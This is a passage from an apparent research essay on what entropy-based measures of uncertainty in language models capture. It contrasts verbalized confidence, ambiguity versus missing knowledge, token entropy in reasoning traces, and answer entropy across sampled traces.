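Verbalized confidence isn't a neutral standard, either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Verbalized confidence generally predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, in both reasoning and ordinary models. Stated confidence and abstention both seem to reflect a readiness to commit, so if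 entropy disagrees with both, that counts less against it than two independent failures would. The same experiment would be a good test of answer entropy, because uncertainty ought to influence what the model does next.

Another approach compares a measure with the uncertainty that the evidence justifies. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that raw entropy over words had almost no correlation with the justified uncertainty. After calibration, a measure based on meaning came close to the justified uncertainty and was stable under paraphrase, though it still depended on the order of the evidence. A model's probabilities can therefore contain useful information about uncertainty even when their raw entropy does not measure it.

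### Ignorance or ambiguity?

Even on the state reading, entropy doesn't show what the model is uncertain about. If a user asks for a prime number below 10, a model that answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often has an entropy of 1.39. A model that guesses evenly among four options on an exam question has the same entropy, but only the guessing model lacks knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes gaps in a model's knowledge from questions with several right answers and from ambiguous questions.

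Researchers often call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from irreducible variation aleatoric. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy captures only the aleatoric kind, because entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. On this view, entropy measures uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real world and the model fits those data perfectly. Those conditions are needed for entropy to show how uncertain the model should be, but the state reading is only that entropy shows how uncertain the model is.

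Papers also use the term "aleatoric" differently. *Semantic Energy* uses it for randomness in generating text, which a user can change with the temperature setting, while Grünefeld and colleagues use it for the inherent difficulty of the task. Entropy can also respond to missing knowledge. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that an entropy-based estimate identified errors much better on questions that needed little or no reasoning, and concluded that the estimate mainly indicates a lack of the required knowledge.

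### What does the entropy of a chain of thought measure?

The September 2026 audit by Papamichalis and Ruane asks this question about token entropy, not answer entropy. A model that writes "Wait, the total is 12" has chosen to write a connecting word, chosen which one, and chosen a number. If s is the probability that the next token is a connecting word or formatting, the entropy at that position is exactly

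H = h(s) + s · H(which connecting word) + (1 − s) · H(which content),

where h(s) is the entropy of the choice between the two types.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a connecting word next, with four such words equally likely, and is otherwise certain of the content to write. The entropy is 1.39 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether a connecting word appears and 0.69 from which one it is. At a position where the model is split evenly between writing 12 and 18, the entropy is only 0.69. Token entropy can therefore be highest where the answer isn't in doubt.

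Papamichalis and Ruane measured these parts in models with up to 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH-500. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, connecting words and formatting accounted for up to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions, compared with at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. The choice among connecting words made up 21% of the distilled model's total entropy, up from 15% in its parent. So training can change token entropy by changing how a model writes, even if its doubt about the answer stays the same.

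In the distilled model, however, the choice of connecting word carried 0.81 nats of information about the first piece of content that followed. Removing these words from the calculation would therefore discard some of the uncertainty about where the reasoning is going.

### Uncertainty at what point?

For a reasoning model, "the model's uncertainty" could refer to its state before the trace, its state at the end of it, or the distribution over all the traces it might write.

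Answer entropy doesn't measure how uncertain a model is before it starts reasoning. Most people have only a rough idea of 347 × 289 until they work it out, but anyone careful will get 100,283 nearly every time. A model that multiplies reliably would likewise have an answer entropy of zero, even if it couldn't give the answer without working. Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters to predict a model's reasoned answers directly, and these often did poorly, which suggests that the answer isn't easily available at the start. Zhou and colleagues did find that certainty near the beginning of a response already indicates how likely the model is to get the question right, but a model can be likely to succeed before it has an answer to be certain about.

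Answer entropy also doesn't measure how confident the model is at the end of a trace. In the ambiguous word problem, every trace settles firmly on either 12 or 18, yet the answer entropy is 0.69. Podolak and Verma suggest that confidence arises from the alternatives a trace explores. If so, the confidence a model states after the trace is a more natural measure of how confident it is at that point.

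Answer entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary across its possible reasoning traces. It is the uncertainty that an observer who knows the model and its settings perfectly, but not the random draws, would have about which answer the model will give. This can differ from the model's uncertainty about which answer is true. The two match if the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Next-token training encourages this for short answers, but training that rewards only correct answers discourages it.

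Someone could still call this distribution the model's uncertainty, just as a person's doubt might show only in the different answers they give on different days. But a single run doesn't have access to the others. In the abstention experiments, a reasoning model had access only to its own answer and trace. If that trace led firmly to 12, it may have contained no sign that half of the other traces would lead to 18. The model might then reasonably answer 12 rather than abstain, even if a user who had seen all the samples would have good reason to reject that answer.
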